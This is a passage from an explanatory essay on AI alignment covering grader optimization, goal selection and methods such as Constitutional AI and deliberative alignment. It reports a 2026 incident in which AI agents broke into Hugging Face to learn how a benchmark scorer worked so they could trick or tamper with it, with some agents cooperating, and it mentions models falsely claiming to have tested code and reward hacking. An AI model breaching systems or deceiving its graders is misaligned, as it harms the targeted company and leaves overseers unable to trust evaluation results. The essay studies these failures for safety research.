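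These models learned to link bad behaviour with certain features of the prompt because the two occurred together in training, so they needn't have intended to hide anything. As with the agent that holds up pictures only in the dark, a clean result on standard tests doesn't show that the bad behaviour has gone.

### Whether the Hugging Face agents were aiming at their grader

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's internal models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR, which evaluates AI models, then investigated with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.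 In their written reasoning, agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Finding solutions to particular tasks was a less common reason.

This looks like the behaviour Turner predicted from a grader-optimizer. The scorer was meant to measure skill at security tasks, but many agents treated defeating it as the goal. An agent that cared only about solving the tasks properly would have had no use for a way to deceive the scorer.

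But other motives would produce the same behaviour. An agent might want to complete its task and consider it complete once the scorer approves. It might also have learned to keep working at any obstacle to finishing a task, without aiming at a score in general. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer depends on what an agent prefers when getting reward and doing the task require different actions. The agent that began the cooperation had concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately, so it wasn't choosing between an honest success and a fraudulent one. Some agents also gave up their own attempts so that others could learn more about the scorer, which is hard to explain if each wanted only a high score for itself, though it fits an aim for the group.

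The scorer was outside the agents, so the incident doesn't show that they contained graders. The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence of their motives, but it may leave out some causes of their behaviour. A more direct test would have such an agent choose between a genuine solution that it knows the scorer will reject and a fake one that it knows the scorer will accept. An agent aiming at the score would submit the fake one.

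The incident does support the practical worry about hard tasks. When honest work has almost no chance of success, even a small chance of fooling the grader looks attractive. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations, ideally by independent researchers, into the motives behind such incidents and how training and deployment produced them.

### Describing conduct instead of an objective

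Some developers describe in writing how a model should behave rather than try to define a quantity for it to maximise. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model then uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and a reward model learns from these judgements. Anthropic's character training is similar. Claude writes several answers to a question and ranks them by how well they fit a trait such as curiosity, and the rankings train another reward model.

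OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. A second model, which can read the rules, selects good examples for the first one to learn from and scores its answers during reinforcement learning.

These methods still rely on graders in training, although nobody has to write a formula for good conduct. The grader's job may be easier because a language model has already learned from human writing what people mean by honesty, and training only has to make it act accordingly. But a grader that judges an answer against the constitution can still be wrong about the facts. If a model falsely claims to have tested a program and the grader can't check, the grader may reward the lie even though the constitution requires honesty. A better-written rule wouldn't help, because the grader still couldn't check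 the claim.

Some evidence also suggests that descriptions can have only a superficial effect. *Shallow Beliefs* tests synthetic document finetuning, in which researchers train a model on invented documents to give it a new belief. The belief was supposed to stop reward hacking from leading to wider misalignment. Behavioural tests suggested that the model had accepted it, but reward hacking still made the model more misaligned. The same method did influence what the model learned from later training when the documents taught it a new association instead of overriding an old one. The experiment shows that a model can give the right answers about a principle while still learning something else from rewards. It doesn't show that constitutions fail, because a constitution involves much more training than the experiment used.

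### Choosing a goal from what the model already knows

Designers could also let a system learn about the world first and choose its goal afterwards. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, Herd (2024) argues that this avoids some, but not all, of the difficulties of creating a goal through rewards. A trained network may already represent things such as diamonds and honesty. Designers would then have to select the right representation and make it the agent's goal, which might be easier than finding rewards that would create the goal.

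Herd gives three examples. The simplest is a language model agent whose designers tell it its goal in words. The second is John Wentworth's proposal to "redirect the search". If training has produced a network that searches for plans to reach some target, engineers would find that target inside the network and replace it with a concept they prefer. The third is Byrnes's plan for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers would identify the activations that represent a good concept, such as human flourishing, and change the agent's value function to give them a high value.

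Selecting a goal this way has an advantage over rewarding behaviour, because the agent isn't searching for examples that would fool the designers. To pick out the concept of diamond, designers can choose their own examples, including pictures of diamonds and of glass, and check which activations respond only to the diamonds. But they still have to know which examples are real diamonds. If the concept they select also covers a kind of glass they didn't test, the agent will have the wrong goal and no reason to correct it.

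Each proposal also depends on other training or on parts that an agent may not have. A language model agent pursues the goal in its instructions because earlier training, usually with graders that scored its answers, taught it to follow instructions. Wentworth's proposal requires the agent to contain a search process whose target engineers can replace without damaging the agent's skills. Neither the Sokoban experiments nor the preference vector in Gemma established that a trained network contains such a process. Byrnes's plan keeps a grader inside the agent and changes what the grader scores highly.

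Byrnes argued in 2025 that designing reward functions remains an unsolved problem. His plan still needs a solution if the agent keeps learning after the engineers have edited it. Suppose they make its value function favour real diamonds, but the reward function still rewards pictures of diamonds. Each time the agent holds up a picture, the value function will predict too little reward, and training will correct the prediction upwards. With enough of these corrections, the agent could come to value pictures. The engineers would have to stop this kind of learning, protect the edited values from it, or supply a reward that agrees with them.
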